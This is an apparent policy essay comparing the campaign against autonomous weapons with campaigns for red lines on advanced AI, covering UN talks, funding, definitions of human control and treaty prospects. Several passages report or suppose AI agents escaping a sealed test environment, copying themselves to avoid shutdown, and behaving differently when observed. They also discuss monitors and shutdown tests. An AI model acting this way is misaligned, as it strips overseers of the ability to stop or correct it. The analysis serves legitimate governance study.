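Existential risk came up about three times as often as the whole category that includes warfare, so critics are right that it was the bigger subject. This gap appeared even though the researchers' search terms included "autonomous weapon" and "weapons system", which should have helped find articles about weapons. But the boundaries between the categories are unclear. A story about an AI that goes out of control and starts a nuclear war counted as existential, and some unsafe military systems belonged under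 "operational misuse", which had 57 entries.

Even if every story about existential risk had replaced another story about AI, the replaced stories would not necessarily have been about weapons. Economic harm alone took up nearly four times as much of the sample as existential risk, yet critics do not accuse reporters who cover unemployment of distracting the public from autonomous weapons. More importantly, the study combines almost three years of coverage into single totals. To detect displacement, someone would have to track weapons coverage month by month and check whether it fell when extinction was in the news.

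A companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), does not fill this gap. It covered six countries over the same period and found that failures of AI safety were not among the leading subjects. However, that category combines extinction with chatbots that work badly, and the study has no separate category for weapons. Both studies drew on the same news database, so neither independently confirms the other.

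Later work suggests the same. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) analysed three prominent American dailies and found that they emphasised everyday uses and current effects of AI over speculative futures. Military AI is also hardly obscure now. CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (2026), a study of 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026, singled out military and defence uses as one of a few "hot topics". The war on Iran began in those months and probably did more to increase coverage of military AI than any campaign could have.

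### Money

The gap in money is much wider. Stop Killer Robots took in 1.2 million Swiss francs, or roughly $1.5 million, between August and December 2025. In February of that year Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, announced plans to spend about $40 million over five months on technical AI safety research. One funder planned to spend about 27 times as much on one branch of AI safety as the weapons coalition received in five months.

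The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Open Philanthropy was offering money to many research groups, while the coalition's accounts cover only its central office. Members such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch pay for their own work on weapons. The coalition's income may also have been unusual in those months, because it had just become financially independent.

Even a large funding gap is poor evidence that AI safety took money from the campaign against autonomous weapons. A donor who pays for safety research because he fears extinction might otherwise have given the money to pandemic prevention, or kept it. To show that money was diverted, critics would need to find donors who funded work against autonomous weapons before 2023 and then switched to AI safety, or who turned down a proposal for such work because they preferred a safety project.

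The coalition's accounts cannot show whether its income fell, because Mines Action Canada, one of its members, managed its money until 2025 and the new association has no earlier income of its own for comparison. Other signs suggest growth. In 2025 the coalition's membership rose by 10 per cent to 301 organisations, and its network of campaigners under 30 grew by more than half.

Grunewald did find grants from before and after the extinction warnings, but they went to groups that work on bias and similar harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 ($114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another critic of the industry, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million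 for work on present harms. Critics who expected funders to abandon present harms in 2023 were wrong, though Grunewald warned that foundations can take a long time to change course, so a later decline was still possible.

Critics also say that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI companies. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, the year of the extinction statement. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, one of whose authors works at the Future of Life Institute, offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success both attracted investors and alarmed people about where the technology was going. ChatGPT may likewise have led donors who had never thought about AI to fund safety research, without reducing donations to disarmament.

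The weapons campaign could still have used a small part of that money. It spent about 481,000 francs in its first five months as an independent body, and one per cent of Open Philanthropy's planned $40 million would have covered about two thirds of this. Funders who worry about AI could therefore have helped the campaign a great deal with little loss to their other work, whether or not they ever took anything away from the campaign.

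### Time and support at the UN

Support at the UN for action on autonomous weapons did not weaken after 2023, which suggests that worry about extinction had not drawn governments away from the issue. The General Assembly continued to vote overwhelmingly in favour of action. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the expert group's draft, and a year later 76 had said so.

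Governments also spent more time on the subject. In May 2025, 96 states attended talks in New York, held in addition to the regular sessions in Geneva. Support might still have grown faster if foreign ministries had not also been preparing for AI summits. Measuring that effect would require knowing how many officials worked on each subject and what they had worked on before.

The lack of a treaty is weak evidence of distraction, because the review conference of December 2021 also ended without a mandate, almost a year before ChatGPT was released and 17 months before the statement on extinction. The consensus rule that kept most states from getting a mandate in 2021 also limited what they could achieve in November 2026.

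Under that rule, new supporters add little unless they include the states that object. A government can also vote for a General Assembly resolution without giving up a weapon or spending anything on the talks. The campaign could therefore have broad support and poor results even if every diplomat involved thought only about autonomous weapons.

The newer campaigns might have hurt the talks through backlash rather than distraction, because calls for worldwide limits on advanced AI could have strengthened the American fear of a global regime for the technology. But Russia would probably have blocked binding rules on weapons anyway.

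### Passed over more than pushed aside

The claim is easiest to defend in a narrower form, that interest in AI risk grew enormously after 2022 but little of the new money and political effort went to autonomous weapons. In some places, worry about extinction clearly influenced what politicians discussed. It took up most of the round tables on risk at Bletchley Park, and in September 2023 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament.

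Even in that case, talk of extinction did not necessarily take attention from weapons. The Commission had left military systems out of its proposed AI law in 2021, long before the statement. If von der Leyen had not mentioned extinction, she would more likely have talked about jobs or disinformation than about drones. The old separation of civilian from military policy explains the neglect of weapons at least as well as fear of superintelligence does.

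Critics can still reasonably blame people who had money or influence and chose not to use any of it on the issue of autonomous weapons. This complaint is about priorities, so it does not require proof that the campaign lost anything it already had. Proof that worry about catastrophe drew people or money away from the campaign would probably have to come from the files of a foundation or a ministry, such as a memo reassigning an official from the weapons talks to an AI safety summit. No critic appears to have published such a document.

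## Can one rule of human control cover both dangers?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons and campaigners for red lines on advanced AI both want governments to protect "meaningful human control". If they mean the same thing by it, governments could reuse a definition that diplomats have argued over for a decade and apply it to AI agents. If they don't, governments could adopt a rule that both campaigns welcome but that does nothing about one of the dangers.

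### Giving control away and losing it

The main fear in the weapons talks is that people will give control away. A commander launches a drone and lets it choose whom to kill, or an officer approves a name without reading the file. In both cases the machine does what its users want, and they could have kept the decision. The red lines campaigners also worry about people who try to keep control and fail because the system works against them. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment that the company had sealed.

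These two failures need different remedies. Someone has to think before a weapon attacks, and someone has to be able to stop an AI system that misbehaves, but doing one doesn't guarantee the other. If an army fits every drone with an off switch that works instantly at any distance, an officer can still send 100 drones to hunt people in a town without considering who lives there. Similarly, a company's directors might spend a month deciding whether to release an AI agent, but their care won't help them stop it if it has copied itself to a server they don't know about.

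A single rule could require both human judgement beforehand and the power to intervene afterwards. Diplomats in Geneva discussed a similar rule in September 2026, and several resisted requiring the power to intervene.

### The argument over control after launch

The expert group's draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the last week of talks, the chair proposed reversing the words to "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate argued that the original word order suggested ongoing human control over the weapon (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement when they design the weapon, plan the mission and decide to activate it.

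Singapore objected to a proposal that people should retain "the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout a system's operation. Its delegate gave the example of an air-defence weapon facing a threat that arrives within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene usefully. This is a good argument for a gun that shoots down missiles but a much weaker one for a drone that spends two hours searching for a target, and a rule could treat the two differently.

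The Red Cross, which wants binding rules, agreed that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A commander might control the effects by limiting the area, the time and the kinds of target before launch, even if nobody could recall the weapon afterwards. Bangladesh's delegate warned that if people may exercise control "directly or indirectly", their involvement could become "merely remote or procedural".

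Portugal said that control has to be human. Britain replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs, although the judgement that applies the law must remain human. Stop Killer Robots had taken Portugal's side in March, when it said in a statement to the group, *Box V* (2026), that chains of command and control "will and must always be human".

Before the group adopted the reversed phrase, Turkey put on record that nobody should read the text as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, or as setting a new legal standard. Other governments are free to read it more strictly, so "Consensus Without Agreement?" is an apt subtitle for EJIL: Talk!'s legal commentary *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

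Governments were least willing to promise that people could intervene while a system is running, which is the part of human control that people who fear losing control of AI care about most. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to adapt the weapons text for advanced AI.

### How the wordings compare

The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives three examples of red lines that concern human control. The first would prohibit weapons that kill people "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability". The second would prohibit AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The third, the termination principle, would prohibit systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost".

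"Meaningful human control" appears in the first and third examples but serves a different purpose in each. In the weapons example, using force without it is unacceptable. The termination principle applies in an emergency, when control has already been lost, and requires that people can still shut the system down. The second example doesn't mention meaningful control and requires only explicit authorisation, which an engineer could give by clicking "approve" without reading the request.

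The expert group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), also has a rule on stopping a machine. In the version that delegates used in March 2026, states should ensure that lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have a mechanism that destroys or disables them automatically. Because of the "and/or", a drone that blows itself up after an hour would comply even if nobody could call it back before then. It would fail the termination principle, which requires that people can end the system's operation immediately.

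The texts come closest on machines that change themselves. The draft asks states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. At the Athens Roundtable, The Future Society recorded a proposal for an outright ban on AI systems that update their own weights in real time. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. In both cases the concern is that a system may change after people have tested it and while they are relying on it. A common rule on self-modification would be easier to write than one on control.

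The expert group and the Global Call also define some of their targets by what a system can do. According to a second United Nations transcript, the chair recorded on the group's last day that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The weapon's intended purpose is irrelevant. A drone that can attack without asking an operator counts as autonomous, even if it has another setting that asks first and the army promises to use only that one.

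An inspector can apply a rule about capability before anyone uses the system, but such a rule also covers systems that would never do harm. One reader of the Global Call's announcement pointed out that evolutionary algorithms, which solve problems by copying and varying candidate solutions, replicate all the time, and that engineers design some industrial controllers never to switch off. Another answered that people can stop any of these with a few commands or by cutting the power. That is a sensible reading, but it means the danger is replication that people cannot contain, and the example as worded doesn't distinguish this from replication they can.

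### Three cases

How would these texts apply to software that proposes a person to attack, a drone that picks its own human target, and an AI agent that copies itself to avoid being shut down?

In the first case, the software ranks suspects from surveillance data, as Lavender reportedly did, and an officer approves each name within seconds. The Global Call's weapons example probably doesn't apply, because it covers only "weapon systems". The expert group's draft excludes the software more clearly, because it covers only weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator intervening. Lavender did not fire anything, and the officer's approval was an intervention, however brief.

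The word "and" in this definition matters because a weapon has to identify, select and engage targets by itself to qualify. The group had dropped "identify" at one stage and then put it back. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, notes a concern that the extra verb would narrow the definition. The chair therefore added that a weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its target. A working paper by Sari (2026) quotes two other definitions that also join "select" and "engage" with "and". A bill in the U.S. Congress, S.4697, instead covers a weapon system that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention. Under that wording, a weapon that chose the target and then waited for someone to press a button would qualify. Software that sent a list of names to an air force probably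 still wouldn't, because it would not be part of a weapon system.

The Athens wording covers more, because it requires meaningful human control over any AI that selects human targets, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon. But the same proposal also requires "explicit human confirmation before any lethal engagement", and the officer does confirm each name. A government could cite this phrase and claim to have complied.

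The proposal would also prohibit any AI system that cannot distinguish fighters from civilians or assess whether an attack is proportionate. Taken literally, this would rule out most software that only ranks suspects, even if officers carefully reviewed the names. A government could reply that the prohibition applies only to autonomous weapons, because the proposal is headed "Mandatory human control for LAWs".

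The drone in the second case searches a square kilometre and attacks anyone it classifies as an enemy soldier. No one confirms the individual target, so the Athens proposal would forbid the drone. The Global Call's example would forbid it too, unless the army persuaded others that limiting the area and flight time counted as meaningful control. That claim would not be absurd, given the Red Cross's argument in Geneva.

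The expert group's draft classes the drone as a lethal autonomous weapon, which makes it subject to the draft's rules but does not automatically ban it. The draft bans such a weapon if nobody can use it lawfully, for instance because its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects. An army that released the drone for 20 minutes over a front line that civilians had left could argue that it met every condition. To close this gap, the ICRC (2026) asked states in August to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly.

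The Red Cross also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house is a military target only while fighters are using it, and they may have left by the time the drone arrives. The draft includes a restriction to "military objects", but only as a measure states should take to protect civilians.

The adopted definition seems to leave another gap, because it distinguishes a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have chosen from a category within which the weapon selects targets. The chair's example of a specific group was a particular formation that personnel had identified. This implies that the definition would cover a drone told to attack any soldier but could exclude one sent after an identified platoon, even if that drone selected which soldier to hit. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia is hard to classify because its operators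 chose both a category, propane tanks, and a particular petrol station.

In the third case, an AI agent learns that its operators plan to replace it and copies itself to another server. The Global Call's self-replication example covers this, and so does the termination principle if people can't shut down the copy. The self-replication example may also cover products that already exist. One participant in the discussion of the announcement cited a late 2024 paper whose title says that frontier AI systems have already "surpassed the self-replicating red line", but doubted that they could yet spread across the internet at full scale. If the paper is right, some models could replicate themselves before the campaign began, and the ban would have applied to them from its first day.

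The weapons text doesn't apply to the agent because the agent is not a weapon. The Athens report lists self-replication and avoiding shutdown as unacceptable risks but doesn't include them in its proposed red lines. Participants instead proposed denying advanced models access to the hardware that hosts them and to large cloud computing and financial services. An agent that stayed within those barriers would have nowhere to copy itself, but participants recognised that a capable model might find a way around the barriers or persuade a person to open an account for it.

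| Case | Global Call's examples | Expert group's text | Athens proposals | Could it escape all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software proposes a person and an officer approves within seconds | Probably don't apply | Doesn't apply | Forbid it unless the approval counts as control | Yes |
| Drone picks its own human target | Forbid it without meaningful control and clear accountability | Regulates it but allows lawful use | Forbid it | No |
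| Agent copies itself to avoid shutdown | Forbid it | Doesn't apply | Limit its access to servers and money | No |

Of the three, only the one that most resembles the reports from Gaza could fall outside every text, so combining the texts would not be enough. A general duty to keep humans in control would help only if it also specified what a person must know and do before an approval counts, and how outsiders could check this.

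### Telling a decision from a rubber stamp

Real decisions and rubber stamps produce the same record, and the Athens participants expected them to remain hard to tell apart. An inspector might see that an officer opened a file at 14:02 and approved the target 20 seconds later. The officer may have barely looked, or may have read the findings of a colleague who had spent all morning on the same house. A minimum review time wouldn't solve this, because an officer can leave the file open without reading it.

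Approval rates are only slightly better evidence. An officer who accepts 95 names out of 100 may be careless, or the software may be right 95 times. To know which, the inspector would need the correct answers, which may never become available in war.

An army could test its own officers by planting false cases, for example by mixing 50 files it knows to be wrong into 1,000 genuine ones. An officer who approves everything would pass all 50, while one who catches four fifths of the errors would pass ten. Such a test would be harder to build into a treaty, because foreign inspectors would need access to intelligence files and targeting software during a war. In its September statement, Turkey already ruled out reading the group's report as a duty to share source code or training data, though the draft had asked only for a voluntary exchange of information about legal reviews, subject to national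 security and commercial secrecy.

The draft did ask states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), another statement to the group in March, welcomed this and called for discussion of the points in a weapon's use at which the bias would arise. But a state could give its officers an hour of training and say that it had done what was possible.

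An unverifiable approval also makes accountability unfair. Under the draft, people and states remain responsible because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Stop Killer Robots argues that accountability requires meaningful control. If an army gives an officer thousands of names and too little time to read them, punishing the officer for one wrong name may satisfy the rule on responsibility while sparing the commanders who made careful review impossible.

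Checking an AI agent is a different problem. Its developers can put it in a sealed network, tell it that they will replace it tomorrow, and watch whether it copies its files. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the article on the OECD's policy site, gives this ability to test as a reason to prefer a red line on self-replication to one on "power-seeking". Copying leaves identifiable traces, whereas power-seeking is much harder to define, since an agent that asks for more computing power may need it to finish its task. The article suggests first defining clearly acceptable and clearly forbidden behaviour, then studying cases to narrow the grey area between them.

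If the agent copies itself in the test, it has crossed the line, but developers learn less than they might hope if it doesn't. Athens participants noted that advanced models had already behaved differently when they knew someone was observing them. According to the article on the OECD's site, a low average error rate is also not enough, because a behaviour red line has to hold against people who deliberately search for an input that breaks the safeguards.

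Weapons testers have a version of this difficulty too. Stop Killer Robots warned in March that realistic simulations can indicate how simple, predictable weapons will behave, but not complex ones. Unlike the AI campaigns, the weapons campaign also faces the problem of testing the people who are supposed to supervise the machines.

The methods that the Athens participants favoured would mostly help with AI agents. They wanted cloud companies to log large computing jobs, monitors to read a model's chain of thought (the working text it produces before answering), and independent testers to examine models before release. An unauthorised copy of a large model needs a lot of computing power, so a cloud company's logs could reveal it, but they would not show whether an officer had stopped exercising judgment.

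Rubber-stamping could still become a problem in AI research. A reader of the Global Call's announcement asked what its limit on self-improvement would achieve if a company let AI direct its research and had a person approve each step. That person might approve each step with little scrutiny and hardly slow the process. "Explicit human authorization" would then do little to protect people from a runaway AI, just as an officer's quick approval does little to protect a family in Gaza.

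### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon challenged limits of this kind that a company had set without a treaty. It gave Anthropic an ultimatum to drop its bans on using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States, and Anthropic refused.

Anthropic objected to the weapons mainly because the technology wasn't ready. In a passage that Amnesty International quotes, it wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that it would not knowingly provide a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. It qualified the first claim with the word "today", so the objection could lapse once a model became reliable enough. Stop Killer Robots, by contrast, would ban even a perfectly reliable machine from targeting people. A limit that depends on the current error rate is not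 a red line in the strict sense, because its supporters would drop it if the technology improved.

Anthropic's weapons limit gives much the same results as the expert group's definition in the three cases. Under the limit, Anthropic would not supply a model for the drone that picks its own target, but the military could use a model to propose targets if a person approves them. The limit doesn't cover an agent that copies itself, which Anthropic addresses in its separate safety framework.

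Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, calls the line between the first two cases a "superficial distinction" in practice, because often the only difference between the two kinds of system is a human who is likely to trust the machine too much. She argues that if Anthropic admits its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable for recommending targets and for the autonomous drone swarms that she says the company has made proposals for.

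Khlaaf's conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because a tool that is too unreliable to act alone can still be useful to someone who checks it. Suppose a model proposes 100 targets and ten are wrong. If a reviewer catches eight of the mistakes, Anthropic's distinction prevents most of the wrongful attacks, but if the reviewer approves everything, it prevents none. Khlaaf is right about armies that review targets in seconds, and Anthropic could be right about armies that review them properly, but the company's limit does not distinguish between the two.

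The signatories of Amnesty's statement also doubt that a supplier can enforce its own limits. They argue that a company may have little say over how an army uses its products after signing a contract, and cite the standoff and reports that Google and Amazon suspended their usual terms of service in contracts with the Israeli government. In April 2026 more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive to keep the company's AI out of classified American military operations.

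The refusal didn't keep Anthropic's technology out of the war on Iran. Amnesty cites an NBC investigation that found Claude and Maven were helping to support the attacks there. By June, when Amnesty published the statement, the Pentagon also had an agreement with OpenAI for AI services and a contract with Google to develop prototypes for military use. A customer can get around one company's limit by going to another supplier, but a treaty or a law would bind every supplier under it.

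Amnesty wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their human rights policies on the military use of generative AI. By 16 June only OpenAI had replied. The closest thing to an answer from Anthropic is Dario Amodei's comment, after the strike on the school in Minab, that a human makes the final decision. That does not address his critics' question, which was whether the person who approves each attack has the time and information to refuse.

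## Does the weapons campaign prepare the way for a treaty on advanced AI?

The United States, China and Russia have never agreed on binding limits for AI. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued in 2020 that rival governments would learn how to agree on such limits from a treaty on autonomous weapons. There is still no such treaty, so evidence for or against his argument has to come from the weapons talks, older arms treaties and what governments have begun to do about advanced AI.

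### What could carry over

The argument depends on governments gaining something from a weapons agreement that they can reuse when they turn to advanced AI. A diplomat who has spent years arguing about what "human control" requires of an army could use those skills in talks about AI agents, even if the weapons talks had failed. Institutions, such as an inspectorate or a duty to report accidents, would exist only if a treaty created them. Norms would spread by analogy, because a government that has accepted human control over killing would find it awkward to reject human control over a powerful AI system.

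The Geneva talks have done little to build institutions. The expert group's draft asked only for a voluntary exchange of information about legal reviews, which would do little to help a body that had to inspect AI companies.

The best example of skills carrying over involves an older treaty. Jonas Gahr Støre was Norway's foreign minister when it started the Oslo Process on cluster munitions in 2007. In September 2026, as prime minister, he and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published a short paper that called for people to keep control of AI and proposed worldwide supervision of it. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how Støre recruited other leaders by text message, with Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreeing within ten minutes. The Oslo Process also began with governments that already agreed,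 so Støre may have learned this approach there, rather than from the campaign to ban autonomous weapons.

The norm of human control now appears in both debates. In a speech to the Security Council on 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and for human control over the use of force, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He presented weapons as one of several dangers from AI and did not present controlling them as a first step towards controlling the others.

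The two subjects have stayed separate at the UN. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That leaves at most 82 of the UN's 193 members that had. But 96 states had attended the talks on autonomous weapons in New York a year earlier, so he must not have counted those talks.

### Weapons as a first case

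Kyle Bogosian, who opposed the weapons campaign, doubted that weapons were the right place to start. He expected governments to agree more easily on civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connectivity. He thought AI weapons looked like an easy subject in 2020 but would become harder as armies found them useful. The war in Ukraine has since made them much more useful, and the November conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

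Aguirre replied that a treaty on internet connectivity would prove little because almost nobody cares about one. He wanted to show that rival armies could agree on something that mattered to them. Together, the two arguments make it hard to choose a practice treaty, because countries would learn little from an easy agreement and might never reach a hard one.

A reader of Aguirre's essay thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from work on science, engineering or profitable services, and he did not see how treaties about warfare would help with that. Aguirre accepted that in that case weapons talks would matter less and civilian bodies such as the OECD would matter more, but he wanted to prepare for several possibilities. So far the reader's expectation looks sound, because companies that sell to businesses and the public build the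 leading models, although some now supply armies too.

They also disagreed about which older treaty to learn from. Bogosian suggested the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which technically covers a simple autonomous weapon, since nobody decides when a mine explodes. But he was unsure whether it had taught anyone much about coordinating on AGI ("I don't know. Maybe."). Aguirre preferred the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which in his view had helped to prevent an arms race and left the biotechnology industry healthy.

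Biology is the closer parallel to AI, because the same laboratory methods can produce a vaccine or a weapon. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. A similar treaty on AI would depend on governments and companies telling the truth about what they were training. Germ weapons were also easier to give up in 1972 than drones are now, because few generals found them very useful.

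### Whether goodwill runs out

The same reader feared that a weapons treaty would change little about either military AI or AGI, and that it would use up the goodwill that countries and companies had for global rules. Aguirre saw no reason to think this goodwill was fixed. He expected each agreement to create precedents and procedures that made the next one easier. He conceded that treaty-making might instead work like lawmaking, where a party has limited political capital. He also conceded that, if he had to choose, a sensible treaty on powerful AI would clearly matter more than one on weapons.

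The reader then explained that he mainly meant goodwill between regulators and the people they regulate. He argued that a company that has had to follow one costly and pointless rule will expect more rules like it and resist them. Another reader worried that if the Future of Life Institute pushed through a bad rule on weapons, governments and researchers would have less reason to trust it on AI. Aguirre answered that arms treaties mostly restrain armies, not industries.

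The history of arms treaties partly supports Aguirre. Many of the people who won the landmine ban went on to campaign for a treaty banning cluster munitions, and the campaign for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons borrowed their humanitarian arguments. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of all three treaties. One agreement helped produce the next, but mostly among governments that were already willing.

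There is little sign that 13 years of campaigning against autonomous weapons has turned AI companies against global rules. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the heads of major AI firms pleaded with the UN in September to set controls on the technology. But The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes a split between executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, who have urged a slowdown, and the heads of Nvidia and Meta, who want to go ahead at full speed. None of these companies has yet had to obey a weapons treaty, so the reader's prediction about resentment is untested.

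### What the failure in Geneva suggests

The failure in Geneva could mean that talks on AI red lines will stall in the same way. Løvold describes how the mandate lost its content. The majority first proposed to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed to understand. It then became an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions", and finally just an instrument.

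An agreement on AI could lose its content in the same way. A ban on AI that people cannot shut down might become a commitment to develop shutdown methods, then a commitment to exchange views on them, without any government having to say it wanted such AI.

Some people close to the red lines campaign doubted that governments would accept a treaty. In December 2025, less than three months after the Global Call's launch, participants in the Athens Roundtable broadly agreed that smaller steps were more practical than waiting for an ambitious treaty. According to The Future Society, these steps included putting red lines into government purchasing rules, financing agreements and model laws that each country could adapt. Participants also said that any universal red line on loss of control would first require the United States and China to coordinate.

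Several participants wanted to present military red lines as interpretations of existing humanitarian law. This would make a new treaty unnecessary, but it could also suit governments that oppose one. In Geneva, one of the changes that weakened the mandate was wording under which a protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law.

On the other, more hopeful reading, Russia and the United States could refuse limits on autonomous weapons and still accept limits on AI systems that might escape everyone's control. Armies want autonomous drones, but no government wants an AI system it cannot control. Kritski and Almeida note that American and Chinese officials returned to talks on AI in May 2026, although neither government was prepared to slow down.

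The strength of this shared interest depends on how likely governments think the danger is. Suppose a government values a decisive lead in AI at 10 points, losing control at minus 100, and an agreement under which everyone holds back at zero. If it thinks its own project has a 5 per cent chance of escaping control, going ahead is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5 points, more than the agreement. At 20 per cent, going ahead is worth minus 12. The two options are equal when the risk is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. The values are invented, but they show how two governments that fear the same catastrophe can disagree about a treaty because one puts the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 20.

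Incidents can change these estimates. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders refer to recent cases in which capable AI systems got around testing safeguards. The American government seems less worried. Støre told Zeff and colleagues that he had heard the American president say that only beating China mattered.

Another reason for hope is that Russia, which did the most to block the weapons mandate, matters much less to a treaty on advanced AI. Guterres said in November that two countries and a limited number of companies hold the capacity to turn AI into weapons, and he presumably meant the United States and China. China had been willing to accept any weapons mandate that everyone else could accept. If the United States changed its mind, a Russian objection would be a much smaller obstacle to an AI treaty than it was in Geneva,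 provided the talks did not require consensus.

Governments' shared interest in keeping control of AI probably makes general statements easy to agree on and specific limits hard, as happened with human control of weapons in Geneva. Each government could agree that nobody should lose control of AI while insisting that its own projects were safe.

### Ways around a veto

Governments have bypassed the consensus rule before, either by negotiating outside the UN at the invitation of one state or by using the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations or adopt a finished text.

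| Treaty | How governments got around consensus | Major powers that have not joined |
|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | Canada invited willing states to separate talks | United States, Russia, China |
| Arms trade, 2013 | The General Assembly voted for a text that Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked | United States, Russia |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Norway invited willing states to separate talks | United States, Russia, China |
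| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | The General Assembly voted to start negotiations | All nuclear-armed states |

Separate talks are fast. The landmine treaty took 14 months from Canada's invitation to the signing ceremony, and the hosts could keep out governments that only wanted to weaken the text. Negotiating in the General Assembly gives a treaty broader legitimacy and lets every UN member take part, including the more than 60 that do not belong to the CCW. But opponents can also join the talks, or boycott them as the nuclear powers did in 2017. The 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted as supporters in November would be enough to start either process, although some of them might not want to move the talks out of the CCW.

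A weapons treaty can achieve a lot without the major powers. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, which makes farmers in those countries safer whether or not the United States has joined. Such a treaty can also discourage companies and banks from supporting the banned weapon. But members may leave when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. Countries that never joined can also keep using or supplying the weapon. The United States, which never joined the ban on cluster munitions, sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023.

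An AI treaty would lose much more of its effect than a weapons treaty if the United States and China stayed out. If 100 countries banned self-replicating AI and an American company built it anyway, the copies could spread to computers in all 100. The members would still have some influence over outsiders. The Netherlands and Japan make equipment that manufacturers need for the most advanced chips. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, has proposed making access to markets conditional on accepting safety principles. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wants buyers to be able to cut off a model in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A cut-off would protect Barbados's banks from a model the country had bought, but not from an agent attacking from abroad.

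### AI laws that leave out armies

Existing AI laws offer little for a joint campaign to build on. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems intended exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, leaves out national defence because the Council's founding statute of 1949 keeps defence outside its remit.

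The exemption in the European law depends on the word "exclusively". If a company sells the same model to hospitals and to an army, the civilian product still has to comply, but a separate version built only for a defence ministry falls outside the law. A ban on self-replicating AI with the same exemption would still allow a military laboratory to build it.

To close this gap, campaigners would need a forum that covers both autonomous weapons and AI agents, such as the General Assembly, or separate treaties with compatible wording. Adding autonomous weapons to the AI Act, or AI agents to a CCW protocol, would not be enough. Campaigners for AI red lines can learn most from the weapons campaign on this problem, because its members know how defence ministries defend their exemptions and which officials have to agree before a government can give one up. They will need that knowledge even if no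 weapons treaty ever comes into force.

### The Global Call's deadline

By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the Global Call wanted by the end of the year. Its organisers had suggested starting with a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement launching negotiations. Governments did not clearly do either, but they did more than in any earlier year.

The leaders' call in September came closest, one day short of a year after the campaign's launch. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body. Mandatory testing could support red lines, but it does not itself prohibit anything. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), Aguirre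 welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination and asked for practical solutions. That month, Donald Trump instead had several top executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of nine countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The original list did not include the United States, China, Google or Meta. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

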